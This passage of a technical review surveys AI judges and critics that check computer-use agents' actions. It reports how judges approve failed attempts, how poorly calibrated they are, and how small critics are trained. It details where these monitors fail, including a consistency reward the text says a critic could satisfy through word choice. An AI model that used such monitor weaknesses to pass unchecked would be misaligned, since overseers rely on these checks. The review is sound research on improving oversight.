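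If half of the 738 actions in OS-Critic Bench are valid, the same calculation gives GPT-4o an approval rate 16 percentage points above the share of valid actions. The excess is 18 points for OS-Oracle-7B, Wu and colleagues' own critic. GPT-5 is as accurate as OS-Oracle-7B but has no excess.

### Failed attempts that pass as successes

*Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of approval bias, which it calls "agreement bias". Its judges assessed whole trajectories, not single actions before execution. The study used about 1,300 attempts at tasks in OSWorld and in VisualWebArena, a set of simulated shopping, classified-ad and forum sites. The web agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, completed 47 per cent of its tasks, and the desktop agent, UI-TARS-1.5, completed 22 per cent.

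Each judge received the screenshots and actions from an attempt and labelled it a success, a partial success or a failure. Only "success" counted as approval. The correct answers came from the tests' checking scripts. Andrade and colleagues first repaired the web scripts, which then agreed with human labels on 98 per cent of a separate set of attempts.

All 14 model configurations approved too many attempts. The excess ranged from 8 percentage points for GPT-5 to 41 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The judges recognised 80 to 96 per cent of the successful attempts but only 34 to 78 per cent of the failed ones. In one failed attempt, the task was to buy the cheapest deodorant in a category with the word "killer" on the packaging. The agent never compared prices and stopped after putting an item in the cart. The judge approved this attempt and wrote a justification.

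Judges are more likely to recognise a failure when it is obvious. Averaged over three models, they recognised 41 per cent of failures in desktop attempts of up to 10 steps, but 89 per cent in attempts of more than 30 steps, where the agent had often visibly lost its way.

*VeriCUA* (2026) reports newer figures for a vision-language model judging whole attempts. The model approved 15 per cent of failed attempts on AndroidWorld, 28 per cent on OSWorld and 25 per cent on ScienceBoard, a test with scientific software. It also rejected 30, 25 and 40 per cent of successful attempts, respectively. The model made many mistakes but did not clearly lean towards approval, so that bias is common but not universal.

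### More reasoning, more votes, more facts

Andrade and colleagues tried the usual ways of improving a model's answers. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the web tasks.

| Method | Failures recognised | Successes recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict without written reasoning | 44% | 91% |
| Written reasoning, then verdict | 47% | 90% |
| Most common of eight reasoned verdicts | 48% | 92% |
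| Written reasoning with web search | 44% | 92% |
| Extended thinking | 55% | 90% |
| Most common of eight verdicts with extended thinking | 55% | 91% |

Extended thinking helped somewhat, but the judge still missed nearly half of the failures. Voting hardly helped because the model gave the right verdict on failed attempts only about 48 per cent of the time. When most of its answers about an attempt are wrong, taking more votes makes the wrong verdict more likely to win.

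Web search did not help the judge, which suggests that a lack of facts was not its main problem, although it may have searched badly or failed to use what it found. Changing the answer format did not remove the tendency to approve either. Verdicts stayed near the favourable end across 28 scoring schemes, some with shuffled or reworded options. Removing the "partial success" option lowered the share of failures recognised from 47 to 36 per cent.

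### Describing success before seeing the attempt

The remedy that Andrade and colleagues propose uses two separate requests to the model:

1. The model receives the task and the first screenshot, and describes how people usually accomplish such a task.
2. The model receives the whole attempt together with its own description, and judges the attempt.

With this method, the judge objected to the deodorant purchase because the agent had not compared prices. The method helped every model tested, at some cost in rejected successes:

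| Judge | Failures recognised, one step | Failures recognised, two steps | Successes recognised, one step | Successes recognised, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 65% | 96% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 78% | 90% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 87% | 86% | 85% |

This is the best evidence that approval bias differs from ignorance, because the added information came from the judge itself. The method also raised Gemini's AUROC from 0.65 to 0.74 when it gave confidence scores instead of verdicts, so the judge became better at telling successes from failures, not just stricter.

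Gemini's accuracy on the web tasks rose from 65 to 74 per cent when it wrote the description and the verdict in response to separate requests, but only to 66 per cent when it wrote both in one reply. The instructions were otherwise the same. Andrade and colleagues attribute the difference to the model adapting its description to fit an attempt it has already seen. Wanyan and colleagues' critic may have this weakness too, since it describes the screen, predicts the outcome and gives its verdict in a single reply.

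The two-step judge also improved results on live tasks. The web agent completed 45 per cent of its tasks alone, 46 per cent with an ordinary judge and 54 per cent with the two-step judge. On the desktop, the figures were 22, 24 and 27 per cent. The web judge intervened when the agent reported that it had finished, and the desktop judge after every five steps. In a smaller test with a simulated robot arm, the ordinary judge lowered success from 24 to 16 per cent and the two-step judge raised it to 32 per cent. Each condition had only 50 attempts, so these differences could be due to chance. Andrade and colleagues did not test the method on single actions before execution.

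### The bias on single actions

*CUARewardBench* tests judgements of single steps, although its judges see them after execution. It compares two sets of instructions. With the lenient set, judges see the attempt only up to the step in question. With the strict set, they see the whole attempt and must also identify redundant steps and the first error.

| Judge | Instructions | Good steps approved (of 182) | Bad steps approved (of 164) |
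|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V | Lenient | 89.0% | 55.5% |
| GLM-4.5V | Strict | 66.1% | 32.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Lenient | 83.0% | 65.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Strict | 85.2% | 66.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Lenient | 53.8% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Strict | 67.0% | 56.7% |

GLM-4.5V, a large open model, had a strong approval bias with the lenient instructions and none with the strict ones. Its accuracy barely changed, from 67.9 to 66.9 per cent, because the strict instructions mostly replaced wrong approvals with wrong rejections. Qwen2.5-VL-72B approved about two-thirds of the bad steps with either set of instructions. With the lenient instructions, the 7-billion-parameter version seems to have had trouble telling good steps from bad rather than a bias towards approval, since it approved about half of all steps. The test probably overstates how often judges approve ordinary mistakes, because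 its makers chose bad steps that looked reasonable.

*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* also provides a counterexample, a judge that assesses proposed steps before they are executed. Its F1 and its agreement with experts were both 88.7 per cent. If F1 treats valid steps as the positive class, the two can be equal only if the judge correctly rejected as many steps as it correctly approved, so it can't have scored well just by approving nearly everything. However, the mistakes in the paper's synthesised trajectories may be easier to spot than those of a live agent.

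*CUARewardBench* also sorts 53 of GLM-4.5V's errors in judging whole attempts by cause. It attributes 19 to faulty reasoning, 16 to misreading the screen, 9 to misunderstanding the agent's action, 8 to missing knowledge and 1 to screenshots that did not contain the answer. In one example of missing knowledge, the agent magnified the whole screen instead of enlarging the text, and the judge didn't know that Ubuntu has separate settings for the two. Missing knowledge accounts for only 15 per cent of the errors, which include wrong rejections as well as wrong approvals.

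### What might cause it

Andrade and colleagues suggest that the bias comes partly from training on human ratings, which can teach a model to please people rather than be accurate. They also suggest that models store knowledge in a way that can't always be retrieved when a question presents it differently. The success of the two-step method fits the second explanation, but the researchers tested neither. A test would have to compare versions of a model that differ only in the relevant training.

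They tested whether judges favour agents built on related models. Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised 63 per cent of the failures of both a web agent built on Gemini 2.0 and one built on GPT-4o. It recognised only 47 per cent for the agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but that agent was stronger, and its failures were probably harder to spot. Gemini 2.0 also recognised fewer of the stronger agent's failures than of the GPT-4o agent's, 28 per cent compared with 42. The judges did not receive the agents' written reasoning, so persuasive text can't be the only cause of the tendency to approve either.

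Another possible cause is a lack of recorded wrong actions. Wu and colleagues note that public collections consist almost entirely of experts' correct demonstrations, so they had to create wrong actions to train their critic. A model trained mostly on correct actions might learn to approve too readily, but nobody has tested this directly. It doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because OS-Oracle-7B was trained on about 150,000 wrong actions and 160,000 right ones, yet still approved half of the invalid actions on OS-Critic Bench. Perhaps artificial errors don't train a critic well enough to recognise the mistakes agents actually make.

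### When a threshold decides whether an action runs

Some systems ask the judge for a probability and carry out an action only if it clears a threshold. This works as intended only if the judge has good *calibration*, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Among actions to which a calibrated judge gives a probability of 0.8, 80 per cent are valid. Mao and colleagues show what follows for a threshold τ. If *r* is the judge's probability that an action is right, then

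P(wrong | *r* ≥ τ) = E[1 − *r* | *r* ≥ τ] ≤ 1 − τ

If a judge's probabilities are accurate and it approves only actions it rates at least 0.9 likely to be correct, at most one in ten approved actions will be wrong on average. If its probabilities are up to 0.2 too high, that limit rises to three in ten. Choosing the highest-scoring of several proposals adds to the problem, because the highest score is often an overestimate.

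A common measure is *expected calibration error*. Researchers sort the judge's scores into ten bins and compare the average score in each bin with the share of actions that were right. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of scores in it. On Mind2Web, the error was 0.106 for Jev, the general model in Mao and colleagues' system, and 0.282 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Even Jev was overconfident in its highest scores, as actions it scored above 0.9 were right 84 per cent of the time. Qwen3-VL-8B gave a score above 0.95 on 77 per cent of the steps, so moving the threshold within the range below 0.95 changed little.

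Specialised critics can have the same problem. Mao and colleagues found that GUI-Critic-R1's verdicts were almost always near-certain. The threshold that worked best on their development data rejected every proposal and left all the choices to a larger model.

A judge can be well calibrated and still not be useful. If 47 per cent of attempts succeed, a judge that gives every attempt a probability of 0.47 is perfectly calibrated but can't separate successes from failures. Andrade and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to correct Gemini's scores with Platt scaling, which uses labelled examples to fit a curve from scores to probabilities. Before the correction, 74 per cent of the scores were between 0.9 and 1, and afterwards 74 per cent were between 0.5 and 0.6. The new scores were more realistic, but the judge's ability to recognise failures rose only from 37 to 40 per cent, because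 no curve can separate attempts that have the same score.

Platt scaling worked better with a finer-grained score, the share of favourable verdicts among eight tries. The share of failures recognised then rose from 41 to 68 per cent. But this required eight verdicts per attempt and 605 labelled attempts from the same test.

The wording of the question also affects the scores. Mao and colleagues usually asked Jev whether an action was "the correct next action toward completing the task", and told it to check the element and any typed value. When the question was "Is this action a mistake?", the score fell from 66.6 to 64.6 per cent. The system got 72 steps wrong that it had got right with the usual wording, and got 35 right that it had got wrong.

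A simple tendency to answer "yes" doesn't explain the loss well, because the new threshold would again cancel most of its effect, and the AUROC also fell slightly, from 0.807 to 0.794. The new question, as quoted, doesn't tell the model to check the element and value, which may explain some of the loss.

### The cost of rejecting good actions

Training can also make a judge reject too many successful attempts. SE-WSM-7B, a specialised critic built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was trained on 860 attempts at 43 tasks in Chrome, with labels from GPT-4o. On *CUARewardBench*, it approved only 20 per cent of successful attempts, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B approved 50 per cent with the same instructions. SE-WSM-7B rejected more of the failures, 91 per cent compared with 69 per cent, but was less accurate overall.

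When a judge checks every step, even rare wrong objections add up. *Screenshots Are Not State* (2026) gives the probability of at least one wrong objection in *T* correct steps as 1 − (1 − ε)^*T*, where ε is the chance of a wrong objection at each step and errors are independent. With a 5 per cent chance and 30 steps, the probability is 79 per cent. *Screenshots Are Not State* proposes checking only the actions that commit a change, such as submitting a form. A typical business task has one to three of these. With two such checks at the same error rate, the probability falls to just under 10 per cent. However, the judge no longer catches wrong turns early, when they are easiest to correct.

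*E-valuator* (2025) keeps the step-by-step scores but limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole trajectory. It treats the scores as evidence in a statistical test that runs as the agent works.

The harm done by a wrong objection depends on what the agent does next. In Andrade and colleagues' live web test, the two-step judge wrongly rejected a successful attempt in 7.4 per cent of tasks. In most of these, the agent checked further and still succeeded, and only 0.8 per cent of tasks turned from success into failure. Correct objections turned about 10 per cent of tasks from failure into success. In one harmful case, the request allowed items from either Ohio or Pennsylvania, but the judge required the cheapest across both states, and the agent ran out of steps trying to get back to the Ohio listings. This judge intervened only when the agent treated the task as finished, so one that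 interrupts after every step could do more harm.

A judge can also abstain. *CUARewardBench* accepts a verdict only if three judgements from two models all agree. For single steps, 82 per cent of the resulting approvals and 85 per cent of the rejections were correct, but the system gave no verdict on more than half of the steps. *VeriCUA* instead has the judge explore the application for evidence before it decides or abstains. On OSWorld, it decided 78 per cent of cases and was right in 89 per cent of those, compared with 73 per cent for the ordinary judge, which decided every case. Sometimes the judge has to look beyond the screenshot, as when an agent compresses an image to less than 600 KB and the screen may not show the size of the saved file.

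## How small critics are trained

The quality of a specialised critic depends heavily on what its training rewards and on its negative examples, which are harder to obtain than examples of correct actions.

### Finding wrong actions

Recordings of people completing tasks contain many right actions but almost no mistakes. Wanyan and colleagues therefore had Qwen2.5-VL-7B choose actions on recorded screens and kept its errors, while Wu and colleagues used rules to alter recorded attempts. For *GUI-Shepherd*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025) had people label 52,000 actions that agents had taken on phones. For *GAIA*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected actions from two versions of the agent UI-TARS and compared them with the recordings. BBCritic, the critic in *Beyond Binary*, is trained on nearly everything an agent could have clicked on the same screen instead of the right target.

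| Critic | Training examples | Source of the wrong actions | What makes them "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Critic-R1 | 11,000 | Choices by Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Fixed rules, confirmed by GPT-4o |
| OS-Oracle-7B | 313,000 | Altered recordings | The rule that altered them |
| GUI-Shepherd | 52,000 | Agents' own actions | Human annotators |
| GAIA's critic | 270,000, later 352,000 | UI-TARS's own actions | Mismatch with the recording |
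| BBCritic | 191,000 steps, each with many wrong actions | Other controls on the screen, then choices by Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Mismatch with the recording |

The easiest way to create wrong actions for training is to replace the right action with a random one. Suppose the user wants to email a Twitter post to someone, and the right action is to click the post's share button. A random replacement might be "stop recording", which a critic can reject without looking closely at the screen. Real mistakes are more plausible. In Wanyan and colleagues' version of this task, the wrong action is to click a button called "Letter", which sounds like a way to send mail.

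When Wanyan and colleagues trained their critic with random replacements instead of sampled mistakes, its accuracy on new instructions fell from 69.2 to 50.5 per cent, below the untrained backbone's 54.9 per cent. Its suggested corrections matched the recorded action in 1.2 per cent of cases, compared with 43.1 per cent for the backbone. Easy examples can explain why a critic learns little, but not why it loses an ability its backbone had. Something else may have gone wrong in that run, in which case the fall overstates the harm done by random replacements.

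Wu and colleagues compared rule-built errors with errors that GPT-4o had picked out. They fine-tuned two critics on the same number of right actions, 50,000, and gave each a different set of 50,000 wrong ones. The accuracy and F1 they report for the 738 actions in OS-Critic Bench determine how many of each kind every version judged correctly:

| Version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Valid actions approved | Invalid actions rejected | Correct verdicts |
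|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 302 | 128 | 430 (58.3%) |
| Fine-tuned, errors picked by GPT-4o | 339 | 70 | 409 (55.4%) |
| Fine-tuned, errors built by rule | 334 | 109 | 443 (60.0%) |
| Fine-tuned on the full training set | 341 | 125 | 466 (63.1%) |
| The same after reinforcement learning (OS-Oracle-7B) | 316 | 186 | 502 (68.0%) |

On a test of this size, a difference between two judges is unlikely to be due to chance if it reaches about 37 verdicts, or somewhat fewer if they tend to fail on the same items. The gap of 34 between the two sets of errors may therefore be real, but the loss of 21 against the untrained model and the gain of 13 could both be due to chance.

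GPT-4o's labels may have done badly because it marks some valid actions as wrong. If half of the actions in OS-Critic Bench are valid, GPT-4o rejected 252 actions there, 81 of which were valid. If it labelled the training data no better, about a third of the actions it marked wrong were right.

The counts also show that fine-tuning alone made the critic more lenient. Even with the full training set, the model approved 39 more valid actions than before and caught 3 fewer invalid ones. All of the improvement in catching invalid actions came from later reinforcement learning on the same data.

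### Checking labels by machine and by hand

To remove faulty labels, Wanyan and colleagues kept only examples on which GPT-4o agreed with the rules. Using a poor judge to filter labels is safer than using it to assign them. Suppose the rules mark 1,000 actions as wrong, but 100 of them are valid. At the rates GPT-4o showed on OS-Critic Bench, it would also reject about 417 of the 900 real mistakes and 22 of the 100 valid actions. Keeping only those examples would reduce the mislabelled share from 10 to 5 per cent.

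The filter removes 483 genuine mistakes from the training data because GPT-4o failed to recognise them. The critic would therefore train on few of the cases in which it most needs to be better than GPT-4o. In practice, the filter made little measurable difference. When Wanyan and colleagues replaced it with random selection, their critic judged 13 fewer of 656 items correctly on new instructions and 5 fewer of 114 in new apps. Both losses are small enough to be chance.

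Chen and colleagues measured more directly how much label quality matters. Half of their 52,000 actions came from complete attempts in AndroidWorld and half from single screens in AndroidControl. Annotators decided whether each action helped or hurt the task, and the researchers left out any they marked "unsure". For comparison, the researchers had GPT-4o label the actions with two sets of instructions, then trained a critic on each set of labels. Experts checked 100 labels from each source.

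| Source of labels | Labels correct | Critic's accuracy | AndroidWorld tasks completed (of 116) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic instructions | 86% | 86.3% | 39 |
| GPT-4o, improved instructions | 92% | 89.7% | 40 |
| Human annotators | 98% | 94.9% | 42 |

The agent completed 38 tasks without a critic, so the differences in the last column are too small to mean much. The critics' accuracy is more informative. It rises with label quality, and no critic is clearly more accurate than its labels. If GPT-4o's errors were random, a critic trained on thousands of examples could average them out and become more accurate than GPT-4o. It did not, which suggests that GPT-4o repeats the same kinds of mistake and the critic learns them. However, a sample of 100 labels has a margin of error of about 7 points at 86 per cent, so a modest improvement over GPT-4o could have gone unnoticed.

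GPT-4o was right far more often on Chen and colleagues' actions than on OS-Critic Bench, where its accuracy was 62 per cent. Their actions were probably easier to judge, since even the critic trained on GPT-4o's basic labels reached 86 per cent.

### Imitating written reasons

A label marks an action as wrong but doesn't give the reason, so several groups add a written reason to each example. In one of Wanyan and colleagues' examples, the user wants to fly from Amsterdam to Athens, then to Cairo, then back to Amsterdam. The agent has entered Cairo as the destination of the second flight and proposes clicking it again. The written reason is that Cairo is already set, while the third flight still goes to Rome. The correction is to change Rome to Amsterdam.

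In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce such text word by word. Let *x* stand for the goal, history, screen and proposed action, *r* for the written reason and *v* for the verdict. The quantity that training reduces is

*L* = −log *P*(*r* | *x*) − log *P*(*v* | *x*, *r*)

The first term is small when the model would have written the same reason, and the second is small when the model would have given the same verdict after reading that reason.

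The two groups behind the 2025 claim differed in whether they gave the answer to the models that wrote their explanations. Wanyan and colleagues withheld it from GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B because they worried that a model that knows the answer would justify it instead of examining the screen. They had the models judge each action several times and kept a reply only if its verdict and correction matched the label. Wu and colleagues told GPT-4o the label, the type of error and its cause, and dropped the examples on which it still disagreed. This gives GPT-4o facts it might have missed, such as that the agent typed before clicking on the field. Neither group compared its method with the other's. In HiViG, the model that wrote the explanations had a different aid, the screen that followed each correct action.

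Written reasons seem to add little to accuracy. GUI-Critic-R1 got 9 fewer of 656 new-instruction items right when fine-tuned without them. When Chen and colleagues used their critic to choose among an agent's proposed actions on AndroidControl, the chosen action matched the recorded one in 65.2 per cent of cases with written reasons and 64.9 per cent without. Reasons may still be useful if the agent reads them.

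The formula suggests why imitation might improve verdicts so little. A reason that explains why the action is wrong already reveals the verdict, so the model can minimise the second term by reading the reason, without looking at the screen. Deciding which reason to write is harder, but that decision affects only some of the words in the first term. The rest is description and phrasing, which a model can imitate without judging the action.

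### Rewarding the critic's own verdicts

Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the model writes its own reasons and earns a reward only if the verdict at the end is right. Both groups used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each training example, the critic writes several replies. The method scores each reply and compares it with the others in the group:

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

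Here *R*ᵢ is the reward of reply *i*, and *A*ᵢ is its advantage. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It also limits the size of each change and penalises the model for drifting too far from its starting point.

Wanyan and colleagues use groups of six and combine three rewards, each of which is 1 or 0:

*R* = 0.8 × accuracy + 0.1 × format + 0.1 × suggestion

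Accuracy is 1 if the verdict matches the label. Format is 1 if the reply has the required parts in the required order. Suggestion is 1 if another language model classifies the proposed correction as similar to the recorded action.

Take the agent that should rename an audio file and proposes clicking "Delete". The right verdict is "Incorrect", and the recorded action is a click on "Rename". Six replies might score as follows, with a mean reward of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.45:

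| Reply | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| "Incorrect", suggests "Rename" | 1.0 | +1.07 |
| "Incorrect", suggests "Rename" | 1.0 | +1.07 |
| "Incorrect", suggests going back | 0.9 | +0.85 |
| "Correct", repeats "Delete" | 0.1 | −0.92 |
| "Correct", repeats "Delete" | 0.1 | −0.92 |
| No usable verdict | 0.0 | −1.14 |

Training strengthens the first three replies, including whatever reasoning led to them. The poor suggestion in the third costs it only a little.

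The weight of 0.1 matters more once the critic consistently judges an example correctly. If all six verdicts are right, but three replies suggest "Rename" and three suggest going back, the first three earn 1.0 and the others 0.9. The mean is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Dividing by the standard deviation makes these advantages as large as if the rewards had differed by 1. If all six replies earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the critic learns nothing from the example.

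Adding the suggestion reward raised the share of matching corrections from 47.7 to 52.4 per cent on new instructions. Accuracy also rose, from 66.0 to 69.2 per cent, or 21 items, which could be chance. Wanyan and colleagues tried other settings too:

| Training of GUI-Critic-R1 | Correct verdicts, new instructions (656) | Matching corrections |
|---|---|---|
| None (backbone) | 360 (54.9%) | 43.1% |
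| Fine-tuning only | 414 (63.2%) | 45.6% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 453 (69.1%) | 49.2% |
| Both | 454 (69.2%) | 52.4% |

Wanyan and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning stage is crucial, but it added only one correct verdict, and its contribution is clearer in the corrections. The critic trained with fine-tuning alone did about as well as a rule based only on action type, which gets 417 items right. Reinforcement learning accounts for nearly all of the fully trained critic's lead over that rule.

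The main reported accuracy is probably a little too high. Wanyan and colleagues compared six weights for the suggestion reward and five group sizes on the same new-instructions test they used for their main result. The settings they chose had the highest accuracy in both comparisons. All the others scored between 66.0 and 68.8 per cent, in no consistent order, which is consistent with much of the variation being noise.

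Wu and colleagues use groups of 16 and replace the suggestion reward with one for consistency:

*R* = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.05 × format + 0.05 × consistency

The consistency reward is meant to correct a problem with ordinary GRPO, which sometimes produced a critic whose reasons supported an action but whose verdict rejected it. A program checks whether the reason supports the action by counting approving expressions, such as "valid" or "align with", and disapproving ones, such as "error" or "not aligned with". If the counts are equal, the language model Qwen3-8B classifies the reason instead. The reward is 1 if the verdict agrees with the reason.

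With this reward, the share of consistent replies rose from 90.5 to 99.6 per cent, while accuracy fell from 66.1 to 65.3 per cent, a difference of 6 verdicts. The reward makes the critic's explanations match its verdicts more often but does not improve the verdicts. Part of the rise in consistency may reflect vocabulary, because the critic can earn the reward by using more of the listed words, and consistency is measured by counting those same words.

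The critic with the consistency reward in this comparison got 482 verdicts right, 20 fewer than the finished OS-Oracle-7B, although the two are described as having the same training. Perhaps it trained for a shorter time. If not, two runs of the same method can differ by more than most of the effects in these comparisons.

### Collecting new mistakes in rounds

Wang and colleagues train their critic to answer with one word, "correct" or "wrong", without written reasons, so every example trains the verdict directly. To obtain examples, they ran UI-TARS on the training screens of AndroidControl and GUI-Odyssey and labelled its actions automatically. A tap counted as correct if its distance from the recorded point was at most 14 per cent of the screen's size. Swipes had to go in the recorded direction, and typed text had to match the recorded text.

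The data collection then goes through a second round:

1. The agent proposes eight actions on each screen.
2. The first critic picks the one it considers most likely to be right.
3. The program compares that action with the recording and labels it.
4. A new critic trains on the old and new examples together.

When the first critic picks a wrong action, it has ranked that action too highly. The second round therefore collects the mistakes that the critic is worst at detecting. Sampling more actions from the agent would mostly repeat mistakes that the critic can already detect.

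The benefit was small. The new examples enlarged the training set by 30 per cent, and the critic's accuracy rose from 83.2 to 83.6 per cent on a test built in the same way. On GUI-Odyssey, UI-TARS 1.5 chose the recorded action on 47.8 per cent of steps with the first critic and 50.2 per cent with the second. Wang and colleagues did not train a critic on the same number of additional first-round examples, so the improvement could come from having more data rather than from how the new examples were selected.

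Automatic labels also limit what repeated rounds can achieve. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which the agent could return to the previous page by tapping a "Back" icon or by using the phone's own Back function, but only one of these matches the recording. A critic that accepts the other is marked wrong, and the next round tries to correct this supposed error. Selecting examples on which the critic and label disagree could therefore raise the proportion of faulty labels. The generous distance limit for taps creates the opposite error, since a tap within the limit may hit a neighbouring control and still count as right.

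Wang and colleagues argue that judging an action relies on intuition, which long reasoning disrupts. They trained a second critic with GRPO to reason before answering, and it reached only 70.8 per cent. But it had 30,000 training examples, about a twelfth as many as the critic that answered immediately, and a fair comparison would give both the same data. The one-word critic has a clearer advantage in speed, since it can score eight proposals in about two seconds.

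### Learning a similarity instead of a verdict

*Beyond Binary* argues against yes-or-no training altogether. Its critic, BBCritic, has versions with 3 and 7 billion parameters. It turns the goal and screenshot into one vector, a long list of numbers. It turns each possible action into another, with the action marked by a red circle on the screenshot if it has a position. The action's score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is higher the more closely they point in the same direction. Training moves the recorded action's vector towards the vector for the goal and screenshot, and moves the other actions' vectors away.

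To see what changes, take the request to buy a black sweater and three candidate actions: "Buy Now", which is right, the cart icon and "Back". Suppose the critic currently scores them 2, 1.5 and −1. In yes-or-no training, the critic converts a score *s* into a probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^−*s*) that the action is right. The loss for a wrong action is −log(1 − *p*), which equals log(1 + e^*s*). Its slope with respect to *s* is

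e^*s* / (1 + e^*s*) = *p*

Training therefore pushes a wrong action's score down with a force equal to its own probability. Nothing else on the screen enters the formula.

BBCritic's contrastive loss puts all the candidates into one expression. Here *s*⁺ is the score of the right action, *s*ₖ that of wrong action *k*, and τ is a constant called the temperature:

*L* = −log [ e^(*s*⁺/τ) / (e^(*s*⁺/τ) + Σₖ e^(*s*ₖ/τ)) ]

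The slope for a wrong action is *P*ₖ/τ, where *P*ₖ is that action's share of the sum in the denominator. With τ = 1, the sum is e² + e^1.5 + e^−1 = 7.39 + 4.48 + 0.37 = 12.24. The cart icon's share is 4.48/12.24 = 0.37, and the share of "Back" is 0.37/12.24 = 0.03.

| Candidate | Score | Push in yes-or-no training | Push in contrastive training | Contrastive push if "Buy Now" scored 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
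| "Buy Now" (right) | 2 | 0.12 up | 0.40 up | 0.03 up |
| Cart icon (wrong) | 1.5 | 0.82 down | 0.37 down | 0.03 down |
| "Back" (wrong) | −1 | 0.27 down | 0.03 down | 0.002 down |

Yes-or-no training pushes the cart icon down three times as hard as "Back", and contrastive training pushes it down twelve times as hard. *Beyond Binary* states that the yes-or-no method suppresses all wrong actions equally, but this contradicts its own formula. More importantly, once "Buy Now" is well ahead (last column), contrastive training nearly stops pushing the other two down, whereas yes-or-no training would still push the cart icon down with a force of 0.82.

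BBCritic uses a temperature of 0.02, which concentrates the push much more strongly on the wrong actions with the highest cosines. If the cosines of two wrong actions differ by only 0.05, the action with the higher cosine is pushed about twelve times as hard.

This helps because a typical screen has one recorded action and dozens of other possible ones. The first stage of training uses an average of 58 wrong actions per screen, mostly controls that software has detected. The second uses about 25 per screen, taken from 64 attempts by Qwen2.5-VL-7B to choose an action. An agent guided by BBCritic-3B succeeded on 66.5 per cent of AndroidControl steps. This fell to 61.3 per cent without the second stage and 64.3 per cent without the first. As with GUI-Critic-R1, training on a real model's plausible mistakes helped more than training on an indiscriminate set of alternatives.

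*Beyond Binary* also trained the two kinds of critic on the same data, with 2 to 16 wrong actions per screen. As the number of wrong actions grew, step success rose from 65.6 to 66.4 per cent with the contrastive critic but fell from 54.4 to 50.8 per cent with the yes-or-no critic. The agent achieved 57.9 per cent with no critic. With 16 wrong actions per screen, the yes-or-no critic scored wrong actions higher than right ones on average. A surplus of wrong examples should make a critic stricter with every action without reversing their order, so this version may have been badly tuned. All other training settings were the same for both methods and may suit the contrastive one better. Yes-or-no training can work, since GAIA's critic learned from equal numbers of right and wrong actions and reached 83 per cent on its own test.

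Contrastive training lowers the score of a "wrong" action most when it closely resembles the right one. This is the method's main strength, but it is also a weakness, because these similar actions are the most likely to be valid alternatives wrongly labelled as errors. For example, "Add to Cart" leads to a purchase, but if the person in the recording pressed "Buy Now", training treats "Add to Cart" as an error and lowers its score more than that of "Back". The effect is visible in BBBench, the test with four levels of action. The larger BBCritic scores a suboptimal but valid action above an invalid distractor 52.7 per cent of the time, while guessing would give 50. *Beyond Binary* showed that the method tolerates randomly reversed labels much better than yes-or-no training does, but errors concentrated on near-right actions are a harder test than random ones.

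A contrastive score is hard to use for approving a single action. Adding the same amount to every score on a screen leaves the loss unchanged, so training never sets the score at which an action becomes acceptable. BBCritic therefore suits a system that chooses among several proposed actions. *Beyond Binary* also doesn't list the earlier steps among the inputs to BBCritic's two vectors. If they are really absent, the critic can't detect whether an agent that should record one video has already done so.

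### What a student can learn from a poor judge

Both groups that called GPT-4o a poor judge of interface actions used it to train their own critics. They had it write reasons for the training examples and discarded examples where its judgment differed from the label. Chen and colleagues also found GPT-4o's labels less reliable than people's, but used it to write the reasons for their critic's training examples.

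GPT-4o can help produce training data for critics even though it misjudges interface actions, because explaining a known error is easier than finding it. If it is told that the agent typed before clicking on the field, for example, it only has to describe what is wrong. In GUI-Critic-R1's data, the labels came from recordings and rules, and GPT-4o's replies were kept only where they matched those labels.

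The teacher model can also match the correct label by luck, so a filtered training set can include examples the teacher doesn't understand. Suppose GPT-4o understands 32 per cent of the examples and guesses on the rest, getting half of those right. It is then right 66 per cent of the time, close to its score on new instructions. About half of the examples that pass the filter are lucky guesses, but the critic can still learn from their correct labels. GPT-4o's reasons for these guesses would be less trustworthy, although Wanyan and colleagues reduce that risk by requiring the correction to match as well.

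The results fit this account. Critics trained only on GPT-4o's judgements of which actions were wrong did no better than GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues' version scored 55.4 per cent on a test where GPT-4o scored 62.2, and Chen and colleagues' two versions were roughly as accurate as GPT-4o's labels. Critics whose labels came from other sources did better, and GPT-4o's written reasons contributed little to that improvement.

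If GPT-4o lacked knowledge of interfaces, a small critic could hardly have learned it from GPT-4o's explanations. It would have had to learn it from the labels, which contain very little information. A yes-or-no verdict conveys at most one bit, so the verdicts in GUI-Critic-R1's 11,000 examples total less than 1.4 kilobytes. The recorded actions that serve as corrections add more. The labels and corrections together still can't convey many facts about how hundreds of apps behave, but they contain ample information to teach a model to check its proposed action against the goal, distrust certain types of action or set a better threshold for rejection. OS-Oracle-7B learned from 313,000 examples and could have picked up more about individual apps. However, its entire gain in catching wrong actions came from reinforcement learning, which reused examples from the fine-tuning stage. Reinforcement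 learning gave the critic no new facts about interfaces, so it must have improved how the critic used what it already knew.

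## Whether small critics hold up on new tests and with live agents

A critic that has learned to judge interface actions in general should beat its backbone on tests that other groups built and help agents that had no part in its training. The critics of 2025 did this in some settings but not others, depending mainly on the platform and on how good the agent already was.

### A phone critic on another group's test

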